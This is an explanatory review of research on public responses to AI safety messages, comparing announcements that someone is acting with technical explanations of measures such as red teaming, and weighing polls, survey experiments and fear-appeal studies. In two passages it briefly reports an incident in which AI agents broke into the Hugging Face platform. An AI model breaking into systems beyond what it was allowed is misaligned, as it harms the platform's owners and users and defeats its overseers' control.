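# How the public responds to AI risk messages about action and to technical explanations of safety measures

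## The two kinds of message and how responses to them are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems carry risks, from wrong medical advice to help with cyberattacks, and the most capable systems sometimes act in ways their makers neither intended nor foresaw. Governments and AI companies respond with safety measures, which are rules, tests, technical features or anything else meant to reduce such risks. They also have to tell the public about these measures, which most people cannot check. A minister with one minute on the radio can say that somebody is dealing with the problem or explain how the remedy works, but rarely has time for both.

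An action message says that a named body is doing something about a risk, with little or no explanation of how the measure works. A technical explanation describes, step by step, how a safety measure works and why it should reduce the risk. It can be in plain English, provided the reader can follow how the measure leads to a smaller risk, but it must explain the measure and not just AI in general. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, advises them to begin by explaining in plain terms how AI works, because people need that foundation to reason about solutions. Such an explanation counts as technical here only if it also explains a safety measure.

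Researchers so far have only partial evidence on which kind of message does more for public understanding, people's sense of safety, trust and policy.

### One measure, described twice

Take the testing of an AI model before its release. A common form is red teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition in a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". An imaginary government could announce such a programme in 62 words:

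> The government is acting to keep advanced AI safe. From this year, the national AI safety institute tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them to the public. The programme covers every major developer in the country, and a full-time team runs it. Ministers receive regular reports, and the institute will expand the programme next year.

It could also use 62 words to explain the testing:

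> Testers can look for dangerous behaviour in an AI model before its release. They write requests meant to make the model misbehave, such as one for help with a cyberattack, and record every answer. Engineers then retrain the model or block the requests that got through, and the testers try again. Each round leaves fewer ways for a user to cause harm.

The pair makes it easier to separate five features that people often run together.

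| Feature | Action message | Technical explanation | A sentence that would add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Present | Absent | "The national institute runs the tests." |
| Whether the measure is binding | Absent | Absent | "A company may not release a model that fails." |
| How it works | Absent | Present | "Testers write requests meant to make the model misbehave." |
| What evidence supports it | Absent | Absent | "In a trial, testers found 18 of 20 planted flaws." |
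| What it cannot do | Absent | Absent | "Testing cannot prove that no dangerous behaviour remains." |

Readers will probably fill some of these gaps themselves. "Tests before release" sounds as if a system must pass before it can be released, but the announcement would also be true if companies took part by choice and ignored the results. If support for the programme rose after people read the announcement, a researcher could not tell whether they liked the institute, the testing or a legal barrier to release that they had imagined.

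People can understand every step of a testing method and still reasonably ask how many problems it misses. Most testing gives too little evidence to support the claim "We tested it, so it is safe". *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that red teaming cannot identify every safety problem that training leaves behind, and that companies' talk of it fits a pattern of "security theater", in which they acknowledge a concern and then point to action already under way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found that for one small fragment of such an argument, with seven parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% confidence in the whole.

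### Five responses that can move apart

Understanding is what a person can correctly state or work out about a safety measure. Felt safety is how safe people say they feel, whether or not they are safe. Trust in the speaker is how ready people are to believe and rely on the body that sends the message. Policy support is agreement that a government should adopt or keep a given rule or programme. Behaviour is what people do, such as signing a petition or buying a product.

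Different measures of people's responses often do not rise and fall together, so researchers cannot rely on just the easiest one to collect. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, surveyed 966 people in the United States about a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that protects data while a program uses it. Some explanations improved people's scores on true-or-false questions about the technology. But in their first survey, only about a fifth of people were definitely willing to use a product or join a study that relied on it, whichever explanation they had read.

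Trust can also change without a change in judgement. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave 500 US adults either a stock disclaimer or a structured account of the risks of asking chatbots about health. The fuller account lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect relative to how widely people's answers spread, but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

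The same message can move two responses in opposite directions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), Americans who saw positive messages about AI and the environment became more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. Whether the messages succeeded depends on what the sender wanted.

Behaviour is the hardest of the five to infer from the others. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). With only 15 data points, the true correlation could be as high as 0.5, so this figure alone is weak evidence. A more direct comparison also found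 a gap between support and signing. Conversations heavy with information raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other conversations, but raised signing by about the same amount (12 percentage points against 13). Although a seven-minute chat is very different from a public announcement, these results are a reason not to infer action from attitudes, particularly for messages that mainly give information.

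### Why more reassurance can be a worse result

A message that makes people feel safe about a measure that fails harms them, because they may drop their own precautions and stop pressing for a better measure. Research on people and machines usually addresses this by aiming for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how trustworthy something is. Zhou and colleagues adopt the same view from earlier work, that the goal is warranted trust rather than the most trust possible.

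Suppose one institute's testers find 18 of 20 planted flaws and another's find six. If an announcement raises trust in each institute by half a point on a seven-point scale, average trust rises, but the public has no better idea which institute to believe. A message that raises trust in the first institute by half a point and lowers trust in the second by the same amount is far more useful, even though average trust doesn't change.

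A study that describes only one safety measure of fixed quality therefore cannot detect calibration, however carefully it measures trust. It needs to describe both a good safety measure and a bad one. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) criticizes researchers for defining and measuring "trust calibration" in different ways, and examines the more basic question of how accurately people judge trustworthiness.

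### What each research method can show

An opinion poll records what people think at one moment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 68% of 1,320 Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, up from 65% in February and March, though the rise could be due to chance. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the center, described the earlier result as a demand for regulation across party lines, and the figures support that description.

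The poll cannot show how those people would respond on hearing that the government had acted. They might be relieved, find the new measure feeble and ask for more, or take the announcement as a sign that the danger is real. There is some experimental evidence for the last reaction. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) gave 246 people, mostly young and recruited at an Austrian university, a short text about radiation from mobile-phone masts. Those whose text also mentioned a precaution felt more threatened than those who read only the basic text.

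A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers. Because the groups are random, a researcher can attribute differences between them to the text. But the setting is artificial, since participants usually read the text only once and are paid to read attentively. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also excluded everyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, whereas a government's public messages also reach people who misunderstand them.

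A vignette study describes a short invented situation and asks people how they would react. Many vignette studies are also survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary details of the situation. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used vignettes about tax, welfare and bail decisions, and *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* varied the traits of AI firms in its vignettes. The method suits safety measures that do not exist yet, but it relies on people to predict their own reactions.

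In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the gap for either of the other features. This is good evidence of what people want in a rule, but the experiment did not measure how they react to a rule already in force, and the features did not include how a measure works.

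A dial test is a focus group in which people turn a dial to rate a message moment by moment, as in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It can identify the sentence at which the audience's ratings drop. It cannot measure how large an effect the message would have on a population, because it has only a few dozen participants and no randomly chosen comparison group.

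### A fair comparison

To separate the two kinds of message, a researcher would need a two-by-two experiment with four texts: one that states an action, one that explains a mechanism, one that does both, and one that does neither.

The "neither" group should read a neutral text on the same subject instead of nothing. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes a study of mobile-phone radiation in which perceived risk tended to rise after people read any brochure, including one on purely technical matters. Joining the two 62-word messages gives 124 words, so adding neutral padding to the other three texts would keep all four the same length without changing the key sentences.

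Both kinds of message need to have the same speaker and tone. Barrett and colleagues cite a familiar framing problem in medicine, where patients accept a drug more readily when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do. Hou and colleagues offer a way to control tone. They edited the same articles into two versions, one with humanlike language about AI and one without, and kept the content the same. Another group read alarming articles to confirm that the questionnaire could detect a change, which is an important check in a study that may well find no effect.

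People who read an explanation of how testing works may infer that somebody is doing it, so the mechanism-only text may also convey a weak message about action. This problem has no simple solution, but researchers should at least ask people afterwards whether they believe the testing takes place.

The sample has to be large. Suppose that *N* people divide evenly among the four texts and that effects are in standard deviations. The standard error of a main effect, meaning the average effect of one factor across both levels of the other, is 2/√*N*. The interaction is a difference of differences: the effect of adding an explanation when the text states an action, minus its effect when the text does not. Its standard error is 4/√*N*. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the effect must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For effects of 0.1 this gives:

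- main effect: *N* = (2 × 2.8 / 0.1)² = 3,136, or about 3,100 people in all
- interaction: *N* = (4 × 2.8 / 0.1)² = 12,544, or about 12,500 people in all

The direct comparison between the action-only and mechanism-only texts falls in between, at about 6,300. Planning for effects as small as 0.1 is reasonable. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* summarises a 2020 review of messages about mobile-phone radiation, which found that advice on precautions had no significant effect on felt risk in general and only small effects on felt risk from phones and masts.

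As of December 2026, a renewed search had found no experiment of this design on AI risk. The closest is by Zhou and colleagues, who independently varied whether a warning explained a mechanism and whether it was general or specific to health. None of their texts described anyone acting to reduce the risk, and the mechanism they explained was why chatbots go wrong, not why a safeguard works. Their four main groups had 384 people in total, enough by the formula above to detect a main effect of about 0.29 and an interaction of about 0.57. They estimated that explanation lowered trust by 0.21 (p = 0.071), but the sample was too small to settle whether it does.

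McCall and colleagues cover the other half of the design. They told everyone that the protection was in place and varied only the explanation. Some people in their second survey received no explanation. However, their subject was data privacy, and only some of their scenarios involved AI.

Research on mobile-phone radiation is closer in form. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, a study in Germany and Greece, compares a basic text, a text with simple precautionary information and a text that explains the precautionary approach, and measures felt risk and trust in the authorities. These correspond roughly to three of the four texts, but there is no mechanism-only text. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, tested whether explaining why precautions work would stop precautionary messages from raising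 felt risk. Their precautions were steps for the phone user, such as wearing a headset during calls, whereas action messages about AI describe measures for which the public must rely on somebody else.

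## The case for telling people what is being done

The argument for action messages is that if most people already want AI made safer, they don't need to be persuaded by a description of how a test works. They probably don't know that somebody has acted, and an announcement can tell them in a sentence without asking them to follow or check a technical claim. Silence may also do harm, since people who hear about a danger and see no response may stop listening. Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right, and the evidence for them is uneven.

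### Most people already want safety measures

This step has the best support, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% felt more excited than concerned. The share who feel more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. People can be concerned without wanting any particular measure, but the Annenberg poll found that most Americans thought the government had done too little, and people in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment preferred rules that put safety first.

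The most detailed figures come from the AI Policy Institute, an interested party. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely US voters online on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. It asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions.

| Exact wording of the options or question | What voters read about it | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
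|---|---|---|---|
| "Regulatory guardrails" or "No regulation" | Mandatory safety and security standards, or responsibility for illegal activity on users alone | 78% | 8% |
| "Focus more on AI safety review" or "Focus more on AI opportunity" | Government checks advanced models for serious risks, or adds no review and helps companies move quickly | 69% | 19% |
| "Safety review" or "Light-touch oversight" | A formal process, compared to the one for new drugs, or companies test their own models | 68% | 20% |
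| "Required review" or "Voluntary review" | Companies must submit models before release, or may choose to | 65% | 22% |
| "Government-led safety standards" or "Company-led safety standards" | Government sets the standards and checks them, or companies do both | 62% | 24% |
| "Do you support or oppose this bill?" | A bill in Congress to require safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| "Do you support or oppose formal safety review for advanced AI models?" | An executive order that some White House officials were considering | 65% | 19% |
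| "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" | Testing that the government was already arranging with AI companies | 59% | 23% |

The first five are forced choices. Voters read a short description of two approaches, then picked one or said they were not sure. The results show which option people prefer, so they depend heavily on the alternative offered. A temporary ban on building more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to guardrails by 66% to 21%. The institute sensibly reads the first result as a "refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The same caution applies to the institute's own 78%, because the alternative there was also no regulation.

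The report also says that its forced choices paired each option with the strongest objection, but the 78% question contains no objection to guardrails. The six of the eight questions that gave arguments on both sides still had majority support, ranging from 59% to 71%. The report mentions split samples, but the toplines don't mark any for these questions. If everyone answered all eight, early questions that mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks may have influenced later answers.

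The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and its release on a January poll, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), says that voters "want lawmakers to act". But the institute published every question, and its figure for people more concerned than excited about AI (56%) is close to Pew's, although the two questions differ.

A more serious problem, which also limits the Annenberg poll, is that support for a proposal doesn't show how people would respond to hearing that it exists. Only the last question in the table comes close to an action message, because it told voters that the federal government "has been working with major AI companies" to test models before release. It drew the least support of the eight, 12 points below the bill to require tests, but the questions differ in too many ways to say why. When asked to choose between the two, voters preferred required review to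 voluntary review by nearly three to one, so a government that announces voluntary testing is describing the approach most of them like less.

### People can judge a measure without knowing how it works

In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. Some people agree with almost any statement in a survey, so 86% is probably too high, but that habit can hardly explain an 80-point gap.

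The question did not specify a mechanism, as the AI Policy Institute acknowledges. An off switch could mean control over the chips that AI systems need, a company's power to withdraw access to a model, or a way to cut the electricity and network at a data centre. According to the report, researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an open problem, so voters were endorsing a goal that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. They could decide from the question whether they wanted an off switch, which may be enough for policy support. But calibrated trust requires people to judge whether it will work, and the question gave too little detail for that.

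The dial tests by Engagious point the same way. On July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, the firm held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It tested a script in favour of safety rules and an opposing "techno-optimistic" one. The safety script moved from present problems, such as job losses and harm to children, to possible catastrophes, and then to six policies:

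- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies must report incidents of concern.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that people can support a rule without accepting the most frightening account of AI. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. An announcement that names the measure should therefore do better with them than one that promises tougher oversight in general.

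Some liberals in the second round worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Naming an institute and a programme doesn't answer her question, because it doesn't explain what happens to a company that fails a test or refuses to take one.

These findings are only leads for a proper experiment, because there was no control group and no group sizes or dial scores were published. The script also called for rules that did not yet exist, which is again different from announcing a rule. Participants found the opposing script weak, especially its promises about health, food and the economy. But Engagious seems to have written both scripts, and a committed opponent might have written a better one. The memo reads like campaign advice. It names no client or funder, and a search in December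 2026 found none.

### Few people can check a technical claim

Suppose a company explains its testing method clearly and adds that its testers found 18 of 20 planted flaws. To check this, a reader would need the test records, access to the model and enough skill to judge whether planted flaws resemble real ones. Almost nobody has these. So a technical explanation still leaves people relying on the speaker, and gives them more claims to take on trust. This conclusion rests more on reasoning than measurement, but it is hard to dispute.

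Most people cannot check technical explanations of safety measures, but they cannot check messages about action either, so this is a weaker argument for action messages than it seems. The difference is that somebody else can more easily check action messages for them. A reporter can find out in an afternoon whether the law bars the release of a model that fails its tests, whereas specialists may argue for years about whether the tests catch most dangerous behaviour. The argument therefore supports announcements that state public facts, but not vague ones such as "the government is acting to keep AI safe".

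Scheffler and Walters (2024) argue in *The Submerged Administrative State* that Americans have lost confidence in government partly because they do not know the agencies that do most of its work, and people undervalue what they cannot easily observe. AI testing fits this description well. In the June poll, pollsters first had to explain that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a federal office that tests AI models. They then asked whether Congress should give it a firm legal basis, and 64% said yes, while 20% were not sure.

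### A warning with no visible response may lead people to look away

Psychologists have studied this possibility for decades, mostly with health messages. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by describing a danger. Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why such messages sometimes fail.

In the model, people first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they go on to judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People who rate both as high act to control the danger, while people who rate either as low control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

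The model predicts that people who hear about a grave risk from AI but no remedy will avoid the subject, and that those who also hear about a remedy will stay engaged. Some polling is consistent with this. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered US voters, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Avoidance could explain this gap, but so could an ordinary preoccupation with rent and wages, or the ease of ticking "likely" in a survey.

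Campaigners have drawn a similar lesson from message tests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, say extinction warnings fail to mobilise people partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report a message test with 1,063 people that supports emphasising nearer harms, such as lost jobs. According to a forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults found extinction the least mobilising of the AI harms it tested. Both tests compared kinds of harm, so neither shows that adding a remedy would have changed the response.

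The fear-appeal experiments are better evidence for that, and they support only a mild version of the claim. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that fear appeals which don't explain how to reduce a risk "can backfire". Witte and Allen's review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found the most defensive reactions when strong fear appeals were paired with weak efficacy messages. But *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages without efficacy statements were only weaker. Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death, and three predictions about when mentioning death should matter all failed, which counts somewhat against Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation.

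Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the effects of telling people that a recommended action works and that they can carry it out, across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals that said the action works had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations on intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no significant difference. Messages with and without each kind of information mostly came from different studies, so they may have differed in other ways too.

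This is encouraging for a government that wants to talk about remedies, but it gives less support to messages that only announce an action. The helpful ingredient was a statement that the response works, and "the institute has begun testing" doesn't include one. The helpful messages didn't have to explain how the response works, and one example just called vaccination the most effective way to prevent tetanus. The evidence therefore favours something between an announcement and a technical explanation, in which the government announces a measure and says that it works. A government can honestly say so only if the measure has been shown to work.

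The messages studied also differ considerably from messages about AI. About 80% concerned health, where the audience can get a vaccine or stop smoking, whereas the public has little control over AI safety measures. On environmental and social topics, which are probably the closest to AI, the average effect of fear appeals was just 0.06. In the Austrian study of mobile-phone masts, mentioning a precaution made people feel more threatened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a visible response calms them.

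The second round of the Engagious dial tests concerns an earlier stage of the model, whether people believe in the threat. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with a real incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", that participants no longer saw talk of catastrophe as fearmongering, and that many were horrified.

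That is plausible, but the script changed in other ways between the rounds, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the incident. The revision added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI was making people "dumber" with the claim that it was "dehumanizing". Participants had backed the six policies before the incident was added, so the incident seems to have strengthened the warning more than it increased support for the policies.

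### When people can see the work

None of the evidence so far comes from telling people about work a government has already done. Buell, Porter and Norton (2017) come closest in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, but they studied ordinary public services rather than AI. The "submerged state" is the part of government that people use without noticing. In one survey they cite, 60% of people who claimed the mortgage interest tax deduction denied having used a government social programme.

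Their first experiment randomly assigned 554 Americans to one of two five-minute videos. One showed a government building up a fictional place called Anytown, and the other showed a computer game, Myst. Anytown viewers scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on trust in government, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.40. They were also more supportive of higher taxes for public programmes (0.28) and less inclined to think that government wastes money (0.67). However, the video made no significant difference to how much of a possible $100 prize participants said they would volunteer in tax.

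One scene shows something quite close to a safety measure. Factories pollute Anytown's lake, the government makes businesses change their practices, and the water clears. The narrator says almost nothing about how the rules work, so this is clearly an action message. But the scene also shows the rules succeeding, which a government announcing a new programme of AI tests cannot honestly do.

The second experiment, in Boston, used real work. It showed 125 people, with an average age of 23, one of three versions of a website about requests to repair things such as potholes and broken street lamps. The first version gave only the totals. The second added a map where people could click on each request that had been opened or closed the day before. The third also showed the large backlog of requests still waiting. Compared with the totals alone, the map of recent work raised trust by 0.33 standard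 deviations and support for government programmes by 0.36. Buell, Porter and Norton (2021) report in the published version of the paper that people whose map included the backlog were neither more nor less trusting than those who saw only totals.

These estimates are rough because each group had only about 40 people. The 95% interval for the gain in trust runs from about 0.06 to 0.59. The comparison also differs from the one a minister would want, because people in the totals-only group could already read how many requests the city had closed, which is a plain action message in numbers. The gain came from also seeing particular jobs at particular addresses. If anything, the experiment suggests that a bare statement of activity builds less trust than one that also shows specific work.

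Boston also supplied records from a phone app that residents use to report problems. From September 2014, city workers could send back a photograph of the finished job. Users who received one submitted 60% more requests over the next 13 months, and the increase lasted for 11 of those months. These records measure behaviour, which surveys rarely capture, but nobody assigned the photographs at random. The analysis compares users with their own earlier record, which removes fixed differences between people. It cannot fully rule out that some users were more likely to receive a photograph because they were already reporting more.

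A further study in the published version traced the gains to two beliefs: that the government was making an effort, and that contacting it made a difference. An AI testing institute could hope to encourage the first belief. The second would be harder to encourage, because residents who ask for a pothole to be filled can see the result, whereas the public doesn't request model tests and can't see the cyberattacks they prevent. The nearest equivalent to a visible repair would be a public record of the models tested, the flaws found and the releases delayed. If the Boston result carried over, listing the models still waiting for a test would erase the gain in trust but not push trust below where it began.

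## The case for explaining how safety measures work

A public record of tests would show people that testing happens, but not why it should make anyone safer. Supporters of explanation think people need to know why. They argue that someone who can follow how a cause leads to an effect can work out which remedies would help and why companies need rules. That person should also be less easily persuaded by hype about AI or by the fatalistic idea that nobody can control it.

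### From cause to effect

The FrameWorks Institute's *Unleashing the Power of How* (2020) makes this argument about social problems in general. The institute, a US think tank, distinguishes explaining something from defining it (saying what it is) and describing it (listing its features or giving its size). Explaining means taking people through the steps from a cause to its effect.

One of the institute's example messages says that 18 of every 1,000 American men were in prison, compared with four in Great Britain, and calls for reform. When the institute tested this kind of message, it did not increase support for reform. People came up with their own explanations, such as American police being better at catching criminals. But a message that explained why the prison population had grown led people to question the system.

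The FrameWorks Institute applies the same reasoning to AI in its guide for campaigners. It criticizes two stories that it says dominate public talk. One presents AI as progress that nobody should resist, and the other as an independent force that threatens humanity. Neither story leaves the public much to decide. If people learn instead that engineers choose the training data and managers choose where to use the system, they can see decisions that a rule could change.

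Explanation may also help people who cannot check a technical claim. A reader of the 62-word account of red teaming learns that the method depends on testers thinking of the right requests, and could then ask who the testers are and how long they get. A reader who knows only that "the institute tests the most powerful AI models" has less basis for such questions. This argument is plausible, but it is not evidence that people ask better questions after reading an explanation.

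### What FrameWorks found about AI

The FrameWorks Institute's main research on AI is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which recommends ways of talking about AI and bias. It draws on interviews, focus groups, and three online survey experiments with 7,867 US adults, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so survey respondents were much less familiar with AI than the public is today.

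In each survey, some people read a short message for at least 30 seconds and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with several statements, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 100. In its methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute reports the results behind its recommendations as "percent change" from the control group.

| What the message explained | What people rated | Change from control | Statistically significant? |
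|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data lead to biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0 and −3.2 | See next row |
| The same two messages | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.8 to +7.2 | Of the six results in these two rows, two at the 5% level and two only at 10% |
| People work on AI at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4 and −6.2 | One at 5%, one only at 10% |
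| AI echoes the biases of society | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8 | No |
| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5 | At 5% |
| AI amplifies the biases of society | AI is unbiased | −4.0 | At 5% |
| AI amplifies the biases of society | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6 | Only at 10% |

All the changes are in the direction the institute wanted, but they are small. If they are measured in points on the 100-point scale, the largest is less than half a step on a seven-point question. The institute tested 32 messages against several sets of questions, with roughly 225 people in each group. With that many comparisons, some results would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance even if no message worked. The supplement gives figures only for results that support the recommendations.

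It is also unclear how much of the change came from explanation. People read that biased results "can cause real harm" and, right afterward, rated whether biased AI can cause harm. They may have followed the reasoning or just remembered the sentence. A control group that read the same claim without the reasoning behind it would have helped separate these possibilities.

The most important gap is in the evidence on policy support. The researchers asked about policies such as compulsory audits of training data, but the supplement reports no effect on those answers. Yet the guide for campaigners says that describing AI as a matter of power increases support for regulation. In the interviews, people who had read that AI amplifies bias went on to suggest government regulation, better training for programmers and notices on systems that use biased information. This is somewhat encouraging, since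 we would expect people to reason about solutions in this way if the argument is right, but nobody interviewed a comparison group that had read something else.

### Why "AI is not conscious" calms people

FrameWorks advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. By the institute's own distinction, this is closer to a definition than an explanation, because it doesn't show how a cause leads to an effect. Even so, it seemed to help in the research. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over human societies. The statement seemed to reassure them, and the conversation moved on to how people could control AI.

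The evidence for this reaction is thin. It comes mainly from six focus groups with 36 people in August 2023 and from interviews with 50 people a year later. In a pilot survey, 250 people answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions. Those who read either of two definitions focused less on AI as conscious afterward. Everyone read a definition, so the researchers could not rule out that answers changed because people were answering the same questions twice.

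Even if the reaction is real and common, it is not evidence about whether a takeover is possible, because the danger depends on what a system can do, what it is trying to achieve and whether people can stop it. A program can find a weakness in a computer network without being aware of anything. Investigators did not have to decide whether OpenAI's agents were conscious to establish that they had broken into Hugging Face. FrameWorks treats fear of a takeover as a misconception but gives no argument that the risk is small, and when it offers the assurance that humans can control AI, it assumes the point in dispute.

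The statement would presumably calm people just as well if every safety measure had failed, so it can make people feel safer without helping them judge how much trust is warranted. FrameWorks itself warns that people who hear that AI lacks human awareness may conclude that it is also free of human error, and trust its results too much. It recommends also explaining how bias gets into the data.

### A company that offers explanations

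An experiment in Singapore seems to give much stronger support for explaining safety measures. For *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho recruited 702 people through Telegram groups in February 2024, and 600 completed the experiment. Each participant graded short descriptions of 40 imaginary AI companies, and the main analysis used the last 27. The descriptions differed in five features, each with a good, a middling and a bad version.

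| Feature | Bad version | Good version | Gain in grade, bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanations of how its AI works | Full explanations | 1.82 |
| Benevolence | No vision of how the technology benefits society, and no use of customer feedback | A vision of the benefits, and feedback guides development | 1.52 |
| Standards | Internal standards only | International industry standards | 0.62 |
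| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in a variety of complex ones | 0.14 |
| Data | A limited amount from public sources | A limited amount designed for the task | 0.02 (not significant) |

The article does not state the ends of the grading scale, but its statistical model predicts a grade of about 2.9 for a company with the bad version of every feature and about 7.0 for one with every good version. Full explanations account for 44% of that difference. Even "selective explanations" raised the grade by 0.87, more than international standards did. In a second task, participants chose between pairs of companies, each with one good feature and middling versions of the rest. They chose the company with full explanations 72% of the time.

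However, participants in the experiment were told only that the company "provides full explanations" of its technology, and they never read an explanation. That statement is much closer to an action message than to a technical explanation. The experiment measures how much people value openness, but it cannot show how they would react to an actual explanation, which might bore them, confuse them or reveal something they dislike.

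The researchers remark that explaining the technology publicly seems to be enough to give people confidence. *AI You Can Trust* (2025), a summary for policymakers from the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, where two of the researchers worked, goes further and says that trust comes from the act of explaining, not from people's understanding. But the researchers did not measure whether people understood any explanation. They had also deliberately left out "explainability", a company's ability to make its technology understandable to ordinary people, because they expected the public to care more about whether some authority had understood and approved the technology.

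Openness can still be a reasonable basis for trust. A company that publishes a full account of its system lets specialists look for mistakes, and ordinary people can benefit from that without reading the account themselves. Participants may have reasoned this way. *Beyond the code*, an online experiment with 537 people, also found that signals of openness about an AI system improved people's relationship with its parent company by raising trust in both the system and the company. But a company can easily promise openness and then publish something useless.

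The low figure for reliability is weak evidence that people hardly care whether AI works, because even the bad version described a system that does its job in standard environments, which is all most people need. A description of a system that often fails might have hurt a company far more.

### Information changed opinions when experience did not

Explaining safety measures can achieve much only if people's opinions about AI can change and don't come only from using it. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that gives some reason for optimism. They hired more than 1,500 American workers for small online jobs and told some that a human manager had assigned their task and others that an algorithm had. They randomly gave each worker either the better-paid job that most wanted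 or the other one.

The job was to read eight comments and rate their tone. Some workers read experts' comments about the benefits of AI, some about its risks and some about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked them whether governments should use algorithms instead of people for decisions such as where to send police patrols or who should get food stamps.

Being managed by an algorithm made workers less satisfied and less diligent but did not change their views on AI in government, whereas the comments they read did. Workers who had read about benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement against illegal building, while those who had read about risks were 8 points less likely. Sceptics became more favourable after reading about benefits, which suggests that people were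 not just picking out what confirmed their views. Opinions about using AI in parole and restraining order decisions barely changed.

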